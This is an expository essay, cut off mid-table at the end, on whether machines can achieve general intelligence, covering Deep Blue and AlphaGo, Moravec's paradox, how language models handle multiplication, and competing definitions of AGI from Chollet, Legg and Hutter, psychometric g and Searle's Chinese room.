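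IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. Dreyfus had a point about how people play, but Deep Blue won by a different method, largely counting through possible moves, which he had thought inadequate. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so there are 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, ways to play the next six moves, three by each side. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second and could get through these in about nine seconds, or faster by skipping clearly bad lines. It scored the resulting positions with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters.

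The same approach fails at Go, a board game with about 250 possible moves in a typical position. Six moves can be played in about 2.4 × 10^14 ways, which Deep Blue would have needed two weeks to search, and nobody had a good formula for scoring a Go position. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks instead. One learned from strong players' games which moves were worth considering. Another learned to estimate who was likely to win, using millions of games that the program played against itself. In March 2016, nineteen years after Deep Blue's victory, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Its design took little from Deep Blue's. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, points out that neither machine could pick up its own pieces.

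In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue showed that he was wrong about chess. Many people then stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had already summed up this habit as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

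This habit, which researchers often complain about, is partly reasonable. Hofstadter had believed that chess requires general intelligence, and a machine that plays at champion level without general intelligence is good evidence that chess doesn't require it. The habit becomes unreasonable when people apply it automatically, without checking how the machine did the task or what else it can do, because then no achievement could count as evidence.

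### Turing on judging machines by familiar ones

Alan Turing discussed a similar habit in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He listed things people said no machine would ever do, such as be kind, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, use words properly or do something really new. People rarely gave reasons, and he suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, designed for one narrow purpose and useless for even a slightly different one.

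Turing thought this was poor induction, because many of the limitations came from the machines' very small storage, which was about to grow. He compared it to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He put the storage capacity of the Manchester computer he worked with at about 165,000 bits, and said he would be surprised if a convincing typed conversation needed more than a billion. That is close to Landauer's later estimate of how much a person remembers over a lifetime. Turing was right that storage would grow enormously, but he expected computers to hold such conversations by about 2000, which was too early.

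He took the objection about novelty from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing gave several answers:

- Lovelace was describing the machine she knew about, and her evidence gave her no reason to think that a machine could learn. It doesn't follow that none can.
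- Machines often surprised him. Someone who knows a machine's rules doesn't thereby know all their consequences, just as someone who knows the axioms of geometry doesn't know all the theorems.
- People who do original work can't be sure that it didn't grow from what others taught them.

He also proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, and noted that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

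AlphaGo's programmers knew how to make a program learn Go, but none of them could have told it how to beat Lee. Its 37th move in the second game startled the professional commentators. The network trained on human games had estimated the chance of a person playing that move at about one in 10,000. Lovelace's sentence is still true if it means only that the machine followed its program, but then it doesn't limit what the machine can come up with.

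### Moravec's landscape and his paradox

In 1998, Moravec described the order in which machines overtake people by comparing computing power to water rising over a "landscape of human competence" (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2021, *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*). Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. The water began to flood the lowlands around 1950 and had reached the foothills by 1998. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

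Moravec based his timing on hardware. He scaled up the computing needed to do the retina's job to estimate that matching a brain would take about 10^14 instructions a second, and predicted that cheap machines would reach this in the 2020s. A high-end graphics card for video games now does about 10^14 floating-point operations a second, so his hardware prediction was roughly right. He also estimated that a person calculating by hand does less than one instruction a second, which is why machines surpassed people at arithmetic so early.

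Moravec based the landscape on an observation from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, now known as Moravec's paradox. He wrote that computers can fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to make a machine that sees and moves as well as a one-year-old.

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains extremely good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. They had little reason to notice because, as he wrote in *The Universal Robot*, "until recently we had no competition to show us up". On this account, "human-level" is a much higher standard for catching a ball than for multiplying. A processor multiplies with a few thousand simple switches, while a person uses billions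 of neurons that evolved for other purposes.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes both the paradox and its explanation in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is. Others, such as predicting share prices, are hard for both. Researchers seldom discuss either kind, because the easy ones are dull and the hard ones seem hopeless. If we count only the tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, then human and machine difficulty will look like opposites whatever the full list would show.

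*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the same point, and gives protein folding as an example of a problem that is hard for both people and machines. That example is now out of date, because DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins accurately in 2020.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill that is easy for machines. The programs that Moravec admired worked in closed worlds with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks, and failed elsewhere because reasoning about everyday life needs common sense. Narayanan suggests that AI improves fastest where it can check its answers quickly and reliably. The machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came ten months after his essay, is consistent with that suggestion but hard to reconcile with his remark that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth.

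He also gives a good reason not to rely on the paradox for forecasts. Recognising objects in pictures used to be a standard example of a task that is hard for machines. Around 2012, performance jumped because of faster chips and ideas that had mostly been around since the 1980s. These criticisms don't refute the weaker claim that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

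### Long multiplication inside a language model

Language models gained abilities in a different order from the one in Moravec's landscape. In 2023 they could write a passable sonnet but often failed to multiply two four-digit numbers, although machines had been better than people at arithmetic for eighty years.

The chips that run a language model do trillions of exact multiplications a second, but these serve to predict text. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs about 200 billion operations to produce one token, a short piece of text such as a word or a few digits. When a user asks the model to multiply two numbers, that multiplication isn't one of these operations. The model can get it right only if training has adjusted its numbers so that the most likely next token is also the correct one. A person's neurons likewise obey complicated equations that the person can't solve.

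The difficulty becomes clear from how the digits of a product depend on each other. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the calculation as follows. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0. Then

s_k = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all i + j = k)

c_k = (s_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10

r_k = ⌊(s_k + r_(k−1)) / 10⌋

Here c_k is a digit of the answer, "mod 10" means the last digit, and r_k is the carry. In 317 × 913, the units give 7 × 3 = 21, so we write 1 and carry 2. The tens give 7 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 2 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The hundreds need three products, 7 × 9 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 3, plus the carry, which makes 74. The middle digits need the most products, and each digit also depends on carries from the digits to its right. A model that writes the answer from left to right, without working through these steps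 first, has to begin with the first digit of 289,421, which a clerk works out last.

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to multiply four-digit numbers. They even let the networks write the answer from right to left. With ordinary training on questions and answers, the networks got fewer than 1% of the products right. They learned the digits at the two ends but never the middle ones, and a larger network did no better.

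The researchers then trained the same small network on examples that included the working, which they gradually removed, and it got every product right. They found that its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results, and its second layer retrieved the ones needed for each digit of the answer. Another fix was to train the network to predict the running total as well as the answer. The network was therefore capable of multiplying, but ordinary training didn't find the right settings.

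The methods that networks find can be quite unlike a clerk's. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small transformer that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It represents each number as an angle and adds the angles with formulas such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Nobody programmed it to use trigonometry.

Large commercial models also make mistakes when they have to answer immediately. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most errors were of two kinds, one of which was lining up the numbers wrongly, as if one had shifted sideways. This seems connected to how models divide numbers into tokens, because GPT-5, which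 reads digits in groups of three, was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three.

The other common error was a wrong carry where a column added up to 9 or 10. Such columns are hard for a model that writes from left to right. The sum 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, but 4,444 + 5,556 is 10,000, so the last column can change the first digit. If a sum has n such columns and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, its chance of a correct answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 such columns, so a 1% error rate per column makes about one answer in six wrong.

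Writing out the working removes much of the difficulty. A model can write down a partial product and read it back later, as Turing's clerk does with paper, so each step is small. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication looks hard only because of how researchers present it to networks, since each step of the school method involves only two digits and a carry. Models don't always use the school method, though. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that they tend to split a product into easier ones. For example, one OpenAI model rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 before multiplying by it.

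That example comes from *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test that asked 67 models to do seven multiplications, five times each. In May 2025 none of them got credit for the hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. The improvement is probably real, but the May 2025 result for the hardest product is unreliable because the answer key was wrong. A JavaScript program produced the key, and JavaScript rounds whole numbers of that size, so the test would have marked a correct answer as a mistake.

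Models can also use a conventional program to do the sum. In the test by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and usually wrote a few lines of Python to do the addition. The remaining errors happened when it didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly. A tool gives a language model the calculator's long-standing advantage over people at arithmetic, provided that the model uses it when needed.

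By October 2026 the strongest models rarely needed a calculator for sums people meet in practice. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 220 problems, 20 of each length, with plenty of space for working. The table shows the number of correct answers for some of the models.

| System | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products | All 220 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
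| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |
| Sketchpad | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 220 |

The first three got every product right. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got some wrong, and their wrong answers looked just like their correct ones, so a user would have had no warning.

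Sketchpad is Mohsenvand's own system, built on a language model with fewer than a billion adjustable numbers. A conventional program lays the problem out on a grid and gives the model three squares at a time, and the model returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. Only 2,446 such inputs can occur, and Mohsenvand checked the model's output for every one, so the system is exact for numbers of any length if the surrounding program is correct. Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can give this guarantee when a model rereads its earlier working, as language models normally do.

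The guarantee required special training and had a drawback. Before the training, the model replied correctly to only 12 of the 2,446 views. A later version that could also hold a conversation scored 5.8 percentage points lower than the original model on school word problems it hadn't seen before.

In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, discussed a model that got about 70% of its answers right. He concluded from such failures that language models don't truly understand multiplication, no matter how much data they train on. If he meant this as a forecast about accuracy, it has proved wrong for numbers of ordinary length. He was right that a high score on a sample doesn't make a model as reliable as a calculator, but people aren't that reliable either. Matsuzaki, a champion, got two of his five products wrong in the last multiplication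 round in Tokyo.

### What a run of overtaken tasks supports

The argument from history is that machines have overtaken people at many tasks that once seemed to need a human mind, so, by induction, they will overtake people at the rest. Its strength depends on how those example tasks were chosen.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of mental task, and compare the hypothesis that machines can eventually do all of them with the hypothesis that ten are out of reach. If machines mastered 20 tasks picked at random, the first hypothesis would gain a lot of support, because under the second there is only about a 10% chance that the 20 would include none of the ten. But engineers don't pick tasks at random. If they always start with the easiest, they will succeed at the first 20 under either hypothesis, so those successes don't favor one over the other. Moravec's flood has this problem, since water covers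 low ground first however high the peaks are.

Engineers built machines to do arithmetic because it was useful and within reach. Chess and Go are better evidence, because people had named them in advance as tasks that seemed to need judgement or intuition. So are some of the abilities on Turing's list, such as learning from experience and using words properly. But games have fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it easier to train machines for them than for most human work. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but, as Narayanan notes, disappointed when people tried to use it for practical work.

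Sceptics also argue by induction. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) lists, among other examples, tasks that researchers had set themselves decades earlier and still couldn't do, including skilled work with a robot arm and answering open-ended questions. Within a few years, language models were answering open-ended questions for millions of people. A long run of failures can reflect the limits of the machines of the time, as Turing said.

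Another argument on that list is that earlier researchers wrongly predicted human-level AI from the methods they had. Their record is a good reason to distrust confident dates. Simon's deadline for human-level AI passed in 1985, and computers took about thirty years longer than he forecast to beat the world chess champion. But they did beat him, so a missed deadline is much weaker evidence that something is impossible.

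The list of tasks is also biased towards what people notice. Chollet, quoted by Yampolskiy, observes that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, since setting any others would be pointless. Machines can judge from a photograph of the retina whether somebody smokes, which no eye doctor had thought of as a skill. Adding such tasks to the list makes machines look further ahead of people without bringing them any closer to doing a person's job. Leaving out the many small things that everyone can do, such as finding the light switch in an unfamiliar room, has a similar effect.

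The record gives good reason to expect machines to master any particular task with clear rules and a quick way to check the result. It is weaker evidence about a single machine that does everything, because until recently each success required building a new machine. Deep Blue could play only chess, for example, and AlphaGo only Go. The tasks that remain are also unrepresentative, because they include those that engineers have tried longest to automate without success and those that nobody has thought worth trying.

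## Whether general intelligence is anything beyond performing many tasks

An engineer could put Deep Blue's chess program and AlphaGo's Go program on one computer and add a few lines of code to run whichever one matches the game. The combined program would play both games at championship level. The engineer could then add programs for arithmetic, translation, tax returns and so on, until the collection covered everything people do. If general intelligence is no more than such a collection, step 2 of the argument from machine superiority is correct, and engineers can build AGI by adding programs for the remaining tasks.

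### Programs behind a selector

Yampolskiy comes close to this view, describing AGI as a superset of all narrow AIs. In 2021 he wrote that one agent combining the abilities machines already had would, on average, outperform any single person across all possible kinds of problem.

The selector, the code that picks the program, can easily choose when the input is a chessboard or a Go board. Real requests are less clear. "Can you sort out Friday?" might call for a calendar, a train timetable or an apology. To choose correctly, the selector has to interpret ordinary language and take account of the speaker's circumstances, which requires much of the intelligence that the list of programs was meant to replace.

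Many requests also need several programs run in the right order. Someone cooking for seven may have to scale up a recipe for four, convert ounces to grams, replace the nuts for an allergic guest, and write the shopping list in Portuguese. With 100 programs, there are 100^10 = 10^20 possible chains of ten. A selector that tried a billion chains a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all, and it would also need a way to check whether each result was right.

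Allen Newell and Herbert Simon ran into this difficulty in the 1950s with their General Problem Solver, as Yann LeCun told James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (2026). They meant the program to solve any problem that someone could state as a search with a test for success. But most interesting searches are far too long. The shortest round trip through 20 cities, for example, is one of about 6 × 10^16 possible routes.

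A fixed collection of programs also has none for a board game that somebody invents tomorrow. *The Relativity of AGI* includes two conditions in its definition of AGI that address these problems. The first is that an agent able to do each of two tasks can usually do them in combination without an explosive increase in resources. The second is that an agent that has practised on a sample of tasks does better on new ones than an identical copy that hasn't practised. A collection of unrelated programs fails the second condition, because adding a chess program doesn't make it better at preparing tax returns. Examiners could test for both conditions, so whatever the collection lacks would show up in its performance.

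### A hundred steps at 99%

Even good programs can combine into a poor one. Suppose a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the result. The probability of success is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a system will finish the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To finish it 99% of the time, each step would need to be 99.99% reliable.

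LeCun has used this formula against language models, and Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues repeat the argument that the models' errors compound as their answers get longer. But the formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the system repeats those steps, only about one step in a thousand ends up wrong, and the chance of getting all 100 right rises to about 90%. Halving the error rate of every step without a check would raise it only to 61%.

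Language models must either correct many of their mistakes or make them much less often than once in a hundred tokens. Otherwise they would get a 1,000-token answer right only about once in 23,000 attempts. The arithmetic therefore doesn't rule out long tasks, but it does show that a collection of programs needs some way to notice when its work has gone wrong. This is difficult for a program that has no information about the purpose of the whole collection.

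### Comprehensive AI services

K. Eric Drexler developed the collection idea much further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described "comprehensive AI services", a large set of systems that each do a bounded job and together cover whatever people want done. One job is developing new services. If a customer needs a translation from a language that no service handles, a development service gathers texts, trains a translator, tests it and adds it to the set. Drexler concluded that people could have general intelligence in this form without building a single agent that pursues goals of its own.

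This approach handles unlisted tasks by adding learning to the list, which implies that a fixed list is not enough. Separate services also might not do as well as one integrated system. Running a company, for example, doesn't divide neatly into separate jobs, and a manager may need what she learned from a customer's complaint to negotiate with a supplier the next day.

Goldfeder and colleagues also favour specialists. They argue that a system with limited resources does best by concentrating them, and that training on one task can harm performance on another. They would use different AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry. As evidence they cite neural networks in which a router sends each input to specialised parts of the network. But these networks blur the distinction between a general system and a collection of specialists, because training adjusts the router and the parts together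 and nobody lists the tasks in advance. An engineer could describe such a network either way, and it would perform the same.

### Learning efficiently

Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from those it has practised. He argued against measuring skill itself because developers can raise a system's skill at a task as high as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A program with a stored multiplication table, for example, gets every entry right without having learned anything. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on Chollet's puzzles, applies the same idea when it defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

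Chollet also distinguished degrees of generalisation. A spam filter that recognises a familiar trick in new wording is robust within one task. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a test Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed for robots, requires flexibility across a family of related situations. Chollet used "generality" to mean coping with unforeseen tasks anywhere in the range of human experience.

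His measure requires deciding how to count what a learner starts with. A model trained on 13 trillion words has had about 100,000 times as many as a child hears by age eighteen, so if the two are equally good with language, the child looks far more efficient. But the child started with an evolved brain, which is a small advantage if we measure it by the size of the genome and a huge one if we count all the lives over which natural selection produced it. Chollet addressed this by writing puzzles that rely only on knowledge close to what people are born with, so that people and machines start from a similar position.

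Intelligence may also involve more than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Henry Molaison is a hard case for Chollet's definition because brain surgery in 1953 left him unable to form lasting memories of new facts and events, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. A defender could reply that he worked out unfamiliar puzzles within minutes, which is learning of a kind. But an experienced surgeon who could learn nothing more would remain very capable, and a definition based only on learning would not count that ability as intelligence.

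### Every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score Υ is a weighted sum of the rewards an agent can expect across all computable environments. An environment whose shortest description is K bits long gets the weight 2^(−K), and the total reward in each environment is at most 1.

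Specialists score very badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. Suppose that chess takes 1,000 bits to describe, and that Deep Blue earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere. Its score is 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). A crude learner might keep a table of which actions earned the most reward after each observation, and usually repeat the best one. If it earns half the possible reward in a single 10-bit environment, that alone adds 0.5 × 2^(−10), or about 0.0005, to its score. Legg and Hutter also contrast Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

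They then improve the crude learner in small steps. It fails at a game that rewards an action only if it differs from the previous one, because its table has no record of the previous action. A longer table fixes that. It also fails at a game about a playground slide. Staying at the bottom earns 1/32 in the first round and 1/64 in the second. Climbing earns nothing in the first round, but sliding down in the second earns 1/4. A learner that considers only the next reward never climbs, but one that looks two rounds ahead does.

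The score is a sum over tasks, so on this definition intelligence is nothing beyond performance, and none of these improvements is a separate faculty of general intelligence. But nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. To do well across all of them, it has to work that out from what happens to it, so learning matters a great deal even though the formula has no term for it.

The weights rest on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula

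2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard choosing 10 as the intelligent response. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor as a foundation for the definition.

A more technical problem is that K depends on the description language. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable choices. Yet a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that any computable agent gets an almost perfect score under some choice of language. The formula therefore defines generality only after someone decides which environments count as simple.

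### A common factor behind the scores

Psychologists have looked for general intelligence in the pattern of people's test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor, g, to explain this. To measure how strong such a factor is, statisticians find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between people. In the simplest case, where n tests all have the same correlation r with each other, it accounts for a share of

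(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The first principal component accounts for 20% of the variance in scores on five unrelated tests, and 60% if every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. For people, the share is typically 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

Researchers have repeated this analysis with language models instead of people. Krakauer cites Ilić and Gignac (2024), who found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also reports a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 with complete results on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and science, one factor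 accounted for 90% of the variation.

Part of that 90% arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, which makes their scores rise together. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the share fell to 77%, which is still high. The share was also 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months. He attributes this second fall to companies beginning to specialise, although seven models are too few to be confident about this.

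He also removed the common factor from the scores and found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, at −0.24 on average. He takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the arithmetic alone would produce almost the same number. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25. The benchmarks that remained positively correlated are more informative. Models that were unusually good at competition mathematics for their overall level tended to be unusually good at graduate-level science, and the same was true of school arithmetic and programming.

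Finding even a strong factor doesn't tell us what produces it. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in language models is largely a proxy for their size. That factor disappeared when he fitted a statistical model that represented size separately.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised a similar difficulty about people in 1916. He suggested that each test draws on many small, independent processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Suppose there are 100 such processes and each test uses 50, chosen at random. Two tests then share 25 processes on average, so they correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. Five such tests produce a factor that accounts for 60% of the variation, although nobody in the example has any general ability.

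The factor in models may also differ from the one in people. Haznitrama and colleagues gave both a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid pointless repeats. People mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened. The models could reread every earlier move, but several still scored near zero when they had to play a difficult version from pictures. (Only eleven people took part.)

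A common factor describes differences among the members of a group. If everyone were equally intelligent, there would be no factor to find, but people could do their jobs just as well. Finding one among language models is evidence that their abilities tend to rise together, but it doesn't show how broad those abilities are.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle thought a different ingredient was missing, namely understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. Somebody passes in a story, in Chinese, about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, followed by the question whether the man ate it. Searle looks up the shapes in his rule book, copies out the shapes it tells him to, and passes back the Chinese for "no". With good enough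 rules, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's, yet he wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program does nothing more than Searle does in the room, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still understand nothing. His critics can respond that his head would then contain an understanding of Chinese that he didn't share. It is hard to see what observation could settle this.

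The dispute over Searle's Chinese room has little bearing on whether AGI is feasible, because Searle assumes that the machine can perform the task. The room answers every question as well as a Chinese speaker would, even questions about a card game whose rules somebody has just explained in Chinese. If he is right, a machine could do everything people do with language and still lack understanding. He was arguing against "strong AI", his term for the claim that such a machine would literally have a mind.

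Understanding, in the sense teachers use the word, affects performance. A pupil who understands a formula can apply it to a reworded problem, while one who has only memorised it often can't. Consciousness might affect performance too. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that several theories about the function of consciousness imply specific cognitive abilities. According to one well-known theory, consciousness makes a piece of information available to many parts of the mind at once, which would help in combining skills. If so, a machine that matched people would need something that does the same job, but whether the machine had any experiences while doing it would be a separate question.

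### Whether people are general

LeCun denies that even people have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he argued on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. One of his examples is chess, in which people have too little memory to search far ahead. Goldfeder and colleagues add that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people.

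Yampolskiy quotes an example LeCun gave in 2019. Suppose a surgeon randomly shuffled the fibres in a baby's optic nerves, each of which has about a million. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual system is built for signals from neighbouring points to arrive together. Chollet mentions a similar bias. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

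Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines in this sense. He also found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

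Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and that within those limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, there are 2^1024, or about 1.8 × 10^308, different rules for turning ten yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. Someone who learned one every second for eighty years would learn about 2.5 billion.

Neither argument settles much. A 1980s home computer would also be a Turing machine if it had enough memory, but it had no general intelligence. It could run any program but couldn't find the ones it needed. Hassabis is talking about learning, which is a stronger ability, but a machine with unlimited time could "learn" by trying every possible program in turn. Nearly all the rules that people never master are patternless, so failing to learn them isn't a weakness specific to the human mind.

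The shuffled nerve is better evidence of specialisation, because it contains a pattern that the brain misses. A scientist could still find that pattern by recording which fibres tend to be active together, working out from this which ones are neighbours, and writing a program that restores the picture. Much of human generality comes from this slow use of paper, instruments and other people's knowledge. Krakauer similarly compares testing AI models without their tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down.

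The disagreement matters less for feasibility than its tone suggests. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, although he thinks this will take several conceptual breakthroughs. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace human-level AGI with a higher goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to surpass people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

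Yampolskiy distinguishes human-level AI, which is limited to what people can do, from AGI, which can learn anything that any agent could learn. He therefore equates AGI with superintelligence. To illustrate human-level AI, he imagines a company unveiling a system that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and explaining that most people can't either. He also suggests that an AI could escape the no-free-lunch theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but this is a mistake, because a rule for choosing algorithms is itself a learning method and the theorem applies to it too. His distinction is still useful. For instance, the proof that no machine can implement AIXI rules out a perfect universal agent, but not a system that matches people.

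*The Relativity of AGI* goes further and proves that, by its definition, a system can be general only relative to a stated distribution of tasks. A system that does well at one kind of task and badly at another will pass if examiners draw every task from the first kind and fail if they draw every task from the second. A smaller change can be enough. If AGI requires success on 95% of tasks, a system that succeeds on every task in the original mixture will fail when examiners make 6% of the new mixture a task it can't do, because its success rate drops to 94%. The paper overstates the result by calling such shifts arbitrarily small, since its proof needs a shift larger than the permitted failure rate. The result is almost trivial mathematically, but it also applies to people. A typical adult would pass on a mixture of everyday tasks and fail on one with many questions about quantum physics.

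### Which definitions require something more

If a definition of AGI counts only listed tasks, two systems that do equally well on those tasks are equivalent, even if one is better at tasks that aren't listed. A large enough collection of programs with a good selector would meet such a definition. OpenAI's charter, which refers to most economically valuable work, looks like a definition of this kind but in practice requires learning too, because jobs change and an employee who couldn't learn a new procedure would soon be of little use.

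Under Chollet's definition, general intelligence is something beyond performing many tasks, and a machine could beat everyone at every task on a list and still lack it. Legg and Hutter's score has no separate term for this extra capability, but an agent cannot score well without it. The general factor is a real statistical pattern in a group's test scores, whatever causes it. If Searle is right, understanding is also something beyond performing tasks, but by his own account no task would reveal that a machine lacked it.

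Step 2 of the argument from machine superiority is therefore defensible if "tasks" include learning unfamiliar ones from about as much experience as a person would need. On this reading, however, step 3 gives the argument less support. Calculators and Deep Blue did not learn unfamiliar tasks, so their victories provide very little evidence. The relevant evidence is how well machines do on tasks they have not practised.

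## Controlled tests of people and machines on the same tasks

The most direct way to find out how machines do on tasks they have not practised is to give people and machines the same new tasks. Such tests are hard to run because their designers have to keep the questions away from the companies that train the models, choose the people for comparison, and decide what each side may remember or look up. Several well-known results from 2026 changed a lot when someone made one of these choices differently.

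### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues test ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of test scores. Each ability counts for 10 points, so a system with 100 points would match a well-educated adult in all ten.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
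| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
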